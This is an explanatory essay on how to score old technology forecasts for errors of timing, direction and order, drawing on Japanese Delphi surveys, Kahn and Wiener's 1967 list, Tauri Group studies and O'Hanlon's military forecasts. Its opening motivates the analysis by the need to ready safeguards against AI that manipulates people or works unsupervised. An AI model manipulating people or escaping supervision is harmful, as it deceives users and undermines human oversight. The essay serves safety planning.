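# Forecasting which AI capabilities arrive, and in what order

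## Timing errors, direction errors and how to tell them apart

Technology forecasting means predicting which inventions or capabilities will arrive, and when. Governments use it to allocate research money, and armies use it to plan weapons that take decades to build. AI researchers use it to estimate when machines will be able to do particular kinds of work. The dates in many old forecasts have now passed, so people can compare those forecasts with what happened.

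A forecaster makes a timing error by naming a technology that does arrive but getting the date wrong, and a direction error by naming one that never arrives. Forecasts whose dates were wrong may still be a usable guide to the order in which technologies arrive if forecasters mostly make timing errors, but not if they mostly make direction errors.

The order in which capabilities arrive matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Safeguards have to be ready for whichever dangerous capability comes first, and a safeguard against AI that manipulates people does little against AI that works unsupervised for weeks. A developer who prepares for these in the wrong order lacks the safeguard it needs first, even if it predicted the overall speed of progress correctly.

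### The kinds of error

A *milestone* is a stated achievement whose arrival someone can check, such as winning a named competition. A *timing error* occurs when the milestone arrives earlier or later than predicted. Japan's national forecasting surveys, which have asked experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, contain a neat example. In the sixth survey, experts put the cloning of livestock from body cells at 2015. They had answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned in exactly that way, as Yokoo (2011) recounts in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

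A *direction error* occurs when the forecaster predicts the wrong advance. The fifth Japanese survey, from 1992, predicted that an international ISDN network (a digital service carried over telephone lines) would reach almost every country by 2004, but another technology took its place. Direction errors also include *omissions*, where nobody listed the main advance. Omissions are harder to measure because a success rate covers only the listed predictions. Yokoo concedes that the surveys may have missed important technologies altogether.

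An *order error* occurs when two milestones both arrive, but in the opposite order to the one forecast. Timing errors cause order errors only when they differ between milestones. If every milestone slips by five years, the order stays the same. Forecasting error can therefore be split into the *shared pace*, which moves all domains earlier or later together, and a remainder, which can change the order. A *domain* is a field in which scorers group forecasts, such as communications or robotics. The remainder was large in the 1992 survey. It contained 46 life-science topics with expected dates after 2010, and assessors judged that 29 of them had already arrived, at least in part, by the end of 2009. Energy and space also had many topics with distant dates, but only one or two came early. Anyone who used the survey to predict the order of arrival would have placed many biology topics too late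 in the sequence.

Whether a forecast was wrong about timing or direction also depends on how specifically the milestone is described. All of the first five Japanese surveys included services delivered over a network, and the 1971 edition expected a worldwide reservation system for transport and hotels by 1980, but none of them mentioned the internet. The forecasters were right and somewhat early if the milestone is people booking hotels over a network, but they missed it if the milestone is the internet itself. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, ran into the same difficulty when they asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge old predictions about weapons. A "technology" in such a prediction could be a component, a complete system, or a capability that some unspecified system gives its user. Forecasts of capabilities are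 easier to get right because several inventions can fulfil them. For AI safety, the capability is usually what matters, though a safeguard may work only against the kind of system its builders had in mind.

### Why "not yet" looks like "never"

On the day a forecast comes due, a capability that will arrive late looks the same as one that will never arrive, and the two can remain indistinguishable for decades, although in principle they are opposites.

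The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method, in which organisers ask experts the same questions at least twice, showing them the group's earlier answers before each new round so that opinions converge. Japan has repeated the surveys, so we can follow forecasts on a single topic over time. The 1977 survey gave 1993 as the date for techniques that prevent cancer from spreading through the body. The 1982 survey asked about this in two separate fields and got 1999 and 2003. In 1987 the answers were 2002 and 2005, and in 1992 they were 2007 and 2011. The ninth survey, completed in 2010, put the development of a preventive drug at 2023 and general clinical use at 2032. At each check, a scorer would have had equal grounds for calling the forecast "late" or "wrong". The repeated postponement is some evidence of trouble, but the dates could also slip this way for a difficult problem that is on its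 way to being solved.

Rewording a forecast can also make a direction error look like a timing error. From 1987 to 2005 the surveys asked about large solar cells made of amorphous silicon that would convert more than 20% of sunlight, which did not arrive. The ninth survey asked instead about cheap, large, thin-film cells of 20% efficiency, without specifying the material. If such cells appear, someone could call the old forecast late, even though it was specifically about amorphous silicon.

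Waiting only partly separates predictions that were late from those that were wrong. NISTEP, the Japanese government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth, first checked the 1971 predictions about twenty years on and found that 64% of 530 topics had come true in whole or in part. It had chosen the 530 from 644 by taking the topics due before 1991 and adding later ones that had already arrived, which raises the rate. When panels reassessed all of the first five surveys around 2009, about 70% of topics had arrived at least in part. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics grows with time, while the unrealised 30% or so does not shrink. This suggests that most topics still unrealised after a few decades will stay that way or stop being meaningful, but it does not identify which ones. In its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023),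 the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, submitted 147 unrealised topics from the fifth survey for judgment again, some thirty years after experts first predicted when they would arrive.

These figures depend heavily on how one counts topics that only partly arrived. An earlier report from the same foundation, *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), compared the surveys at equal ages. Twenty years after the first survey, 28% of its topics had fully arrived and another 36% had partly arrived. For the fifth survey, the figures were 10% and 58%. The later forecasters did slightly better than the earlier ones if partial arrivals count as successes, but only about a third as well if they don't.

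Some scoring rules don't distinguish events that happen late from events that never happen. Kott and Perconti describe one that counts a forecast as successful if the event falls within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A prediction made in 2000 for 2010 succeeds if the event comes between 2007 and 2013. An arrival in 2014 and no arrival at all both count as failures, so the failure rate doesn't show how often forecasters were wrong about what would happen rather than when. The rule comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), which also measured separately whether the events had happened at all. Forecasts that relied on expert opinion did best on that measure, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, came closest on the dates, which suggests that predicting what will happen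 and predicting when are partly separate skills.

### Scoring dates and scoring order

In an invented example, a forecaster in 2016 gives an *even-chance date* for each of four milestones, A to D. This is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The table shows two ways events might turn out.

| Milestone | Forecast | Late outcome | Reversed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
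| A | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
| B | 2022 | 2025 | 2024 |
| C | 2024 | 2027 | 2022 |
| D | 2026 | 2029 | 2020 |
| Average signed error | | 3 years late | 0 |
| Average size of error | | 3 years | 4 years |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |

In the late outcome, every milestone arrives three years later than forecast, but in the predicted order. In the reversed outcome, the errors are +6, +2, −2 and −6 years. They average zero, so the forecaster looks unbiased despite getting the whole order backwards.

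*Rank correlation* measures how far two orderings of the same items agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. A common version, Spearman's, ranks the items by forecast date and by actual date, takes the difference *d* between each item's two ranks, and computes 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items. In the late outcome, every *d* is zero and the result is 1. In the reversed outcome, the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and the result is 1 − 120/60 = −1. A good result on only four items is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect.

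The usual score for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, always saying 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random between 0 and 100% scores 0.33 on average. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an analysis of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, reports a score of 0.207 for the combined forecast of the site's users on yes-or-no questions.

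Suppose the invented forecaster gave each milestone a 25% chance of arriving by two years before its even-chance date, and 75%, 90% and 95% by two, four and six years after it. At the end of 2024 the stated probabilities for A to D are then 90%, 75%, 50% and 25%. In the late outcome only A has happened, and the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) / 4, or 0.22. In the reversed outcome B, C and D have happened and A has not, which gives a worse score of 0.42, as it should. At the end of 2026, however, the late outcome scores 0.21 and the reversed outcome 0.08. In the reversed outcome all four milestones have arrived by then, and the forecaster had given each at least an even chance of doing so, so the wrong order no longer worsens the score. A forecaster can therefore get a good Brier score with a worthless ordering, and which outcome scores better can depend on the date of the check.

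One practical advantage of order over dates is that the sequence of two milestones is settled as soon as one arrives, whether the other is late or will never come. By the end of 2022 in the reversed outcome, C and D have happened and A and B have not. That settles the order of five of the six pairs, and the forecaster had all five wrong. A strict scorer would still have to wait before calling these order errors, since A and B might turn out to be direction errors, but the wait makes little difference to someone deciding which safeguard to build first.

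### Shifting and shuffling the dates

Real forecasts usually get both the pace and the order of milestones partly wrong. Two tests can separate these errors. The first multiplies every predicted wait by the same factor, which changes the pace but keeps the order. If this improves the score, the forecaster had the pace wrong. The second reassigns each milestone's predicted dates to another milestone, which keeps the overall spread of dates but destroys the order. If this makes the score much worse, the forecaster knew something about which milestones come first.

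In the invented example, making every wait 1.5 times longer changes the forecast dates to 2022, 2025, 2028 and 2031. In the late outcome, this cuts the average miss from three years to one. Assigning the original dates at random gives an average miss of 3.6 years across all 24 possible assignments, so the forecaster's pace was wrong but the ordering was useful. In the reversed outcome, multiplying every wait by the same factor never brings the average miss below 3.5 years. Random assignment cuts it from 4 to 2.5, so the forecaster's ordering was worse than a random one.

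Levermore (2023) applied this test to 32 narrow tasks from a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore lengthened and shortened the predicted times by factors of 1.2 and 1.5, shuffled the dates between tasks, and computed a Brier score each time. Shuffling the dates worsened the score slightly more than any of the timing changes did.

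Anyone reusing this design should fix two weaknesses. Levermore drew only one random shuffle, and another could have scored better or worse. The usual remedy is to draw thousands and see where the real forecast falls among them. The analysis also rounded probabilities down to the last one the researchers had stated, so small shifts in timing can have an exaggerated effect. For example, with a cut-off 5.5 years after the survey, a task given a 50% chance of arriving within five years counted as 50% likely. Multiplying that wait by 1.2 moved the date to six years, past the cut-off, and the task dropped to 10%.

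Another problem is that a full shuffle disturbs a forecast far more than a shift by 1.5 does. The even-chance dates in the survey ranged from three years, for winning at poker, to fifty, for proving top mathematical theorems, and a forecaster needs little insight to avoid swapping those two. Shuffling only among milestones with neighbouring dates would be a tougher test. It would also be more relevant to alignment, where the capabilities in question may arrive within a year or two of each other. Shuffling also can't reveal omissions, because it only rearranges the milestones somebody listed.

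### Why old forecasts teach less than hoped

Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that apply simple tools like these to long-range forecasts, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was mostly disappointed. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists seven reasons why it is hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more. Some of these make forecasts of order as hard to learn from as forecasts of dates, while others are less of a problem for order.

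Vague wording makes it hard to judge both the timing and the order of predictions. One prediction from 1964 said a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, the date this came true shifts by decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another prediction from the same year said "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no accuracy figure. Nobody can say how late either one was, or which came first, without deciding what these terms mean, and a scorer who already knows the history can choose meanings that make the forecaster look right or wrong.

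Missing confidence levels make it harder to score a forecast's dates than its order. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if each was given a 50% chance and a poor one if each was given 90%. Most old forecasts give no probability, or say only "likely", so they cannot be given a Brier score. Their order can still be scored with a rank correlation, which needs only the dates, but a reader cannot tell whether the forecaster was sure that one thing would precede another or thought they would arrive at nearly the same time. Scorers sometimes remove the hedges that forecasters did include. Kott and Perconti rewrote statements like "possible, if research goes well" as plain assertions that the technology would exist by 2020.

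Muehlhauser complains that anyone can make many correct forecasts by making easy ones, so accuracy means little without a baseline, such as a naive method, to compare it with. This is somewhat less of a problem for forecasts of order, because they can always be compared with a random ordering, whose rank correlation with the actual order averages zero. But a forecast will easily beat chance if it is full of pairs whose order almost anyone would guess, such as a machine writing a decent school essay before it writes a bestselling novel. A better baseline would be the ordering that an educated outsider gives after five minutes' thought, which takes very little effort to collect at the time of the original forecast.

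Weak incentives affect every part of a forecast. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range exercises seem never to have been checked by their own organisers or funders, so participants had little reason to try hard. The remaining reasons have less to do with order. The records needed to check a forecast can be missing or contradictory, which matters most for predicted quantities such as the number of large cities. Few studies can show which method improved accuracy, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work avoids many of these faults, but his questions were about topics like elections and economic growth, and the results published by 2019 mostly covered horizons of five years or less.

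Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of long-range forecasts. Its main flaw was that it treated every statement as a claim that some event would first occur in about a given year, which led to many strange judgments. For example, a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 describes a level on a date, so it can't be scored as early or late. Collections in which all the predictions share one target year have a similar limit. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements about military technology, nearly all for 2020. Such a list can show how often forecasters picked things that came, but it can't be used to test whether they got the order right, because it contains no predicted sequence.

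## Technology forecasts since the 1960s, scored by field

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which contains the most famous list of forecasts with a single target year. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and the book drew together five years of the institute's work. The list names 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely by the end of the century. Because the innovations share a deadline, the list doesn't predict their order, but it covers many fields, so it can show whether forecasters choose correctly more often in some fields than in others. If they do, any predicted order that mixes reliable fields with unreliable ones will include innovations that never arrive.

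### Scoring the 1967 list

Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated the 100 forecasts on a five-point scale for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the scale. The last column below matches each rating to an error type.

| Rating | Label | Meaning | Error type |
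|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that came true | None |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true | None |
| 3 | Not Yet | Might happen, but hasn't so far | Timing error, if it does happen |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong | Direction error |
| 5 | What? | "What were they thinking?" | Direction error |

The scale nearly separates errors of timing from errors of direction, which few scoring schemes attempt. But judges who chose "Not Yet" were guessing about the future, and some of those items may never arrive. The scale also doesn't account for developments that the forecasters failed to predict.

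Averaging the ratings then loses much of the separation. An average of 3 could mean that all eight judges expected the innovation later, or that four judges chose "Bingo" and four chose "What?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. Seven ratings of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" average 2.125, so the forecast fails even though seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. Four ratings of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" average exactly 2, so that forecast passes even though only half the judges thought it had come true. A forecast's score therefore depends on how much it impressed people as well as on whether it was right. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked categories is technically improper, but guesses that it makes little difference to the overall picture.

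About 45% of the forecasts were right. Albright sorted them into nine fields: computers and communication, aerospace, defense, materials, biotechnology and agriculture, health and humans, infrastructure and transportation, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. If the nine fields were roughly equal in size, about 41% of the forecasts outside computers and communication were right.

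Muehlhauser lists the four items that the judges rated best and the four they rated worst:

| Best-rated | Worst-rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Human hibernation for hours or days |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
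| Multiple applications for lasers and masers (the microwave counterpart of lasers) | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defense |

The forecasts in the right-hand column failed for different reasons. Nobody in 1967 knew how to make a human hibernate. Nuclear explosives already existed, so the forecast that they would be used in mining depended mostly on whether people would want to use them that way. A forecaster who understands a technology can still make a direction error by misjudging the demand for it.

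### How much depends on the scorer

Other people have scored the same list and reached different totals. Andy Hines, who runs a graduate program in foresight at the University of Houston, scored the 100 items alone and tried to be strict. He judged that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 that had happened. The share that came true therefore ranges from about a fifth to nearly three-quarters, depending on who scores the list and whether near misses count.

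Hines had gone back to the list because Albright's figure seemed low. Hines and colleagues had previously put the accuracy of their own forecasts at about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78% for his. The gap between these figures and Albright's is what one would expect if people score their own forecasts generously, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the forecasts were different.

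A scorer's strictness affects the comparison between fields less than the overall percentage, because a strict scorer lowers every field's score and a lenient one raises it. The gap between computing and the other fields can therefore remain under either scorer. This reasoning fails if the items in one field are more open to interpretation than those in another. Albright's judges agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

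### Equal confidence in unequal fields

Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. According to Muehlhauser, they may have expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, or they may have meant only that 90–95% of them had a "great likelihood" of arriving, a probability that might be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

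Muehlhauser leans towards the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If everything on this second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the 100 innovations on the first list must have had a probability above 83%.

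On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. If they gave every item 92.5% and 45% of the items came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or 0.47, which is worse than the 0.33 that random probabilities average. On the milder reading, with 77.5% for every item, the score is 0.35, still slightly worse than random. Muehlhauser compares the result with laboratory studies in which untrained people, answering general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty, were right 70–80% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which makes it harder to hold them to any number.

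The overconfidence was much worse outside computing. If every item is assigned a 92.5% probability, a field where 80% came true scores a respectable 0.18, while a field where half came true scores 0.43. Kahn and Wiener stated their confidence in the list as a whole and didn't single out computing as safer. A reader in 1967 would have learned little from that statement about which fields would produce the predicted advances first, although the answer turned out to be fairly clear.

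A panel could still easily test whether Kahn and Wiener got the order right by rating the 25 "less likely" items on the second list alongside the original 100. If a smaller share of the 25 had arrived, Kahn and Wiener would have shown some ability to rank innovations despite being badly wrong about the probabilities.

### Was computing predictable, or were its forecasts easy?

Albright attributes the computing result to important trends that forecasters could already see in 1967. Equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Greater capability makes more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment and contribute, which helps keep the trend going.

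Trends of this kind would help forecast the order in which applications arrive, as well as the dates. Suppose one application becomes practical when computing is 100 times cheaper and another when it is 1,000 times cheaper. If the cost halves every two years, they arrive after about 13 and 20 years. If it halves every three years, they arrive after about 20 and 30. A forecaster who misjudges the trend gets both dates wrong but the order right, because the error is only in the pace the two applications share. This works only while cost is the main obstacle. If the first application also needs an unrelated invention or a change in the law, it can arrive after the second.

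It is less clear that trends explain Albright's numbers. Luck could account for some of the gap, because nine fields share only 100 forecasts. If every field had 11 forecasts, each with a 45% chance of coming true, a given field would get nine or more right about 1.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the nine fields would do that well is about 13%. If computing had more than 11 forecasts, luck is a less plausible explanation.

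The computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right. Lasers needed only two uses to have "multiple applications", and the item lists eight. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" predicted more of something that existed. The communication item names satellites, lasers and light pipes only as possibilities, so any technology that made communication cheap would have fulfilled it. By contrast, hibernation for months is a definite threshold that nobody had come near. But the forecast of satellite broadcasting to homes was specific, and the judges still rated it among the best.

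However, vague wording doesn't always raise a forecast's score under Albright's rules, because it makes judges disagree, and one or two ratings of "Not Yet" can push an item over the cut-off. The forecasts that gain most are easy to fulfil in a way that every judge recognises, such as "pervasive business use of computers".

Muehlhauser's complaint about the missing baseline applies here. A 1967 poll of informed people on the same 100 items would have shown whether they too found the computing items obvious. If they had given those items an 80% chance and the others 40%, Kahn and Wiener would deserve no special credit for the computing forecasts, because other informed people would have expected the same difference between fields. If they had given items in all the fields about the same chance, the success in computing would be more impressive.

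In a much smaller study from 1981, Parente and Anderson-Parente's forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right thirty years later. As a baseline, someone tossing a coin for each item would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The forecasters may have chosen obvious cases, but including developments they expected not to happen kept them from scoring well simply by predicting that everything would occur.

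Albright's explanation also relies on hindsight. In 2002 he knew that the computing trends had continued. Gordon Moore had published his observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, now called Moore's law, only two years before the book appeared. Other trends looked just as solid in the 1960s. Aircraft had been getting faster for decades, but airliners did not keep getting faster after that. A proper test of the explanation would require choosing the trends before checking the forecasts.

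Older forecasts also suggest that the field with the most accurate forecasts can change. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, gives Wise's results for 18 technological areas. In the median area, 45% of forecasts were right, almost exactly Albright's overall figure, and half the areas fell between 38% and 51%. New materials had the highest share of correct forecasts, 78% of 18, and housing had the lowest, 18% of 22. In Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, however, materials was one of the eight fields where no more than about half the forecasts came true.

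Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Forecasts of a capability such as persuasion may therefore be less accurate too, because they partly predict how people's behavior will change.

Albright's account probably explains some of the gap, since cheaper computing made many of the listed applications possible. But measuring how much would require forecasts from other collections, scored by other people.

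### Two samples from the Tauri Group

The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became Bryce Space and Technology, built a much larger collection of scored forecasts for the US Defense Department in two stages, which later summaries often treat as one. The first stage, in 2011, produced about 300 verified forecasts, which Fye and colleagues analysed in their 2013 article. The second, a 2012 report by Carie Mullins, expanded the collection. According to New Space Economy, a news site, analysts went through 300 documents in total, extracted 2,279 forecasts, judged 2,092 clear enough to assess, and verified 1,055. The 2013 article's findings describe only the smaller 2011 sample, even though the article came out after the larger report.

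The group recorded separately whether an event had happened and whether it had happened on time. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, defines a forecast as *realised* if the event has occurred, and as *successful* only if its timing also met the 30% rule from the previous section. Where the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event has to fall inside that range to count as successful.

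Under this rule, a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 succeeds if the predicted event happens between about 1990 and 2010. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* this way, including some about population and energy, and 12 (38%) succeeded. This is somewhat below Albright's 45%, even though the rule allowed an extra ten years, but the two samples differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

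The two measures divide forecasts into those realised on time, those realised at the wrong time, and those not realised. Only the second group is certain to contain timing errors. The third contains both direction errors and forecasts of events that are merely late.

Verifying the forecasts took a lot of judgment. The team wanted at least two independent sources for each forecast, and researchers graded how much they had to interpret the wording. Some forecasts in a 1964 RAND Corporation report described things that already existed. One predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. Taken literally, that forecast was off by 42 years, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood it.

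Unverified forecasts could also distort the results. In the larger 2012 sample, about half of the assessable forecasts never received a verdict. An event that happened usually leaves a dated record, while it can be hard to establish that something never happened anywhere. If the unverified forecasts failed more often than the verified ones, the published success rates are too high.

### Whether, when, and in which field

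Fye and colleagues found that experts did best at predicting whether events happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. If the quantitative forecasts succeeded more often under the 30% rule, experts must have made more timing errors, where a forecast came true at the wrong time, and probably fewer direction errors, since fewer of their forecasts had not come true at all.

Wise found that specific expertise was unrelated to accuracy and that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to it. Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods, but people use different methods for different questions. An analyst extending a trend usually predicts a quantity, such as the cost of launching a kilogram, whereas an expert panel often predicts something with no history to measure. This difference in subject matter could explain some of the apparent difference in skill between methods.

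The three Tauri studies disagree about whether forecasters tend to predict events too early or too late. Fye and colleagues found that the two errors were about equally common. In the larger sample of the 2012 report, forecasters were more likely to predict an event too late than too early, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces the report's main findings. In the 2018 study, the two errors were again about equally common.

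All three comparisons probably undercount late events. The team measured timing by subtracting the predicted date from the actual one, so it could include only events that had already happened. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 that comes true in 2030 would be thirty years late, but in 2012 it had no actual date and was left out of the average. An even balance of early and late arrivals among the events that had happened therefore suggests that late arrivals will be more common once the remaining events occur.

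Fye and colleagues report that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others. Because they used different forecasts and scorers from Albright's, their result supports his finding and makes luck a less likely explanation for it. Kott and Perconti found a similar advantage for information technologies over physical ones in the military forecasts they assessed.

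This support is weaker than it first appears, because Fye and colleagues found that technology area had no statistically significant influence on accuracy. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a significant influence. A test across all areas can miss a real advantage in one or two of them, so the result doesn't rule out a computing effect, but the sample was too small or too noisy to establish one. Fye and colleagues also say that their data do not explain why computing and robotics did better. Albright's theory would predict the better result for computing, where costs fell steadily, but it is less clear that robotics had a comparable trend.

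Albright's comparison suggests that a forecast about computers deserves more trust than one about hibernation. Even firm evidence that computing forecasts are more accurate would be of limited help in predicting the order of AI capabilities. Nearly all of those capabilities fall within computing, and the comparison gives no reason to expect one kind of software before another.

In the larger sample, six of the eight methods did significantly better than a random guess, and extending numerical trends did best. But Mullins could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its recorded attributes. In a 2019 review, Muehlhauser was also sceptical of the random guesses that the team used for comparison in the 2011 and 2018 studies. A random guess needs a known set of possible answers, such as whether a border will expand, shrink or stay put, and most technology forecasts don't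 have one.

### The long-range follow-up

Mullins's 2018 study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, covered forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Its 16 source documents, most of them from governments or international bodies, yielded 435 verified forecasts across six domains.

| Domain | Verified forecasts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
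| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Apart from the economy, the domains have similar success rates, and several have few forecasts. Technology did about as well as demographics, but that doesn't mean the two are equally predictable. Demographics seems easier to predict, because most of the people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born, but demographic forecasts often specify an exact quantity, while a technology forecast may need only one working example somewhere. The economy's low score could partly reflect the forecasting methods. Just over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did worse than trend analysis in the study as a whole, and only 10% used quantitative trends.

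In this sample, the effect of a forecasting method is hard to separate from the effect of the document that used it. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded only 16% of the time, but all 61 came from a single document. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, ranging from 20% in a UN report on agriculture to 68% in *Outlook for Space*, a NASA study. The most informative comparison is between two NASA documents on space from the 1970s. In *Outlook for Space*, which used numerical trends, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, compared with 15 of 37 in the other, which described trends qualitatively. Because the agency, decade and general subject were the same, method is a more plausible explanation for this gap than for the differences in the pooled figures, though the two sets of forecasts may have differed in difficulty.

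The studies' results also differ on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Kott and Perconti report that in the smaller Tauri sample, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. They add that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers only forecasts between ten and 20 years ahead. In the 2018 study, success rates were similar at ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%), and beyond 20 years (36%).

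That flat line is compatible with misses of many more years in longer-range forecasts, because the 30% rule allows three years on either side for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. The rule is even less informative about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose someone in 2000 forecast one technology for 2028 and another for 2032. If the first arrived in 2036 and the second in 2023, both forecasts would count as successes, even though the second technology came thirteen years before the first.

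## Twenty-nine military technologies, 2000 to 2020

Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they expected by a fixed date. A forecaster can instead predict how far each field will have advanced by a given date, which makes it easier to see whether the forecaster expected the big changes in the right fields. In 2000, Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, forecast how far 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. He graded the forecast himself in 2018, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*.

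The original forecast was part of an argument about whether a "revolution in military affairs" was coming. In the 1990s many American defense analysts believed it was, and expected warfare to change as much as it had in the 1930s and 1940s with blitzkrieg, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. They often cited Moore's law and claimed that fields such as rocketry, bioengineering and ground vehicles were starting to progress at similar rates. Some wanted the United States to cut its combat forces and overseas presence to pay for research and new weapons. O'Hanlon doubted that other fields were keeping up with computing, so he examined them one at a time.

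### Three grades of progress

O'Hanlon gave each technology one of three grades. A *moderate* advance improves performance, such as speed, range or lethality, by a few percent or at most a couple of tens of percent over the twenty years. A *high* advance improves it by perhaps 50 to 100 percent. A *revolutionary* advance lets forces do important things on the battlefield that they couldn't attempt before. O'Hanlon calls these terms "subjective and somewhat imprecise", and they don't cover improvements between roughly 20 and 50 percent. His companion forecast, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018), also gives a stricter definition of revolutionary change, as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete.

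He began with physics, rejecting predictions that new sensors would make the oceans transparent because light and radio waves penetrate at most 100 to 200 meters of water. He then read the scientific, engineering and defense literature to see what researchers were developing. Some analysts expected light vehicles moving at up to 200 km/h to replace heavy tanks, for example, but he found little in engine or armor research to support this. Finally, he asked experts, including some at major weapons laboratories, to comment on his draft grades. The approach assumes that because major weapons often take about two decades to develop, much of what armies will use in twenty years is already in a laboratory.

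FitzSimonds (2001), a US Navy captain, reviewed O'Hanlon's book, *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*, and found the projections reasonable but the evidence thin. O'Hanlon relied heavily on newspapers and popular periodicals, and he didn't name the experts or say whether they had agreed with the grades.

### How the grades held up

In 2018 O'Hanlon left 19 of the 29 grades unchanged and revised the other ten.

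| Grade in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19) | 17, including ships, armor, fuels, jet engines and stealth | 2: radar and radio sensors; missiles | 0 |
| High (8) | 7: chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons, biological weapons | 0 | 1: robotics |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2: computer hardware; computer software |

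His highest and lowest grades were reliable, but the middle grade, "high" progress, was wrong for all eight fields he gave it to. Two other fields did make high progress, and he had rated both as moderate.

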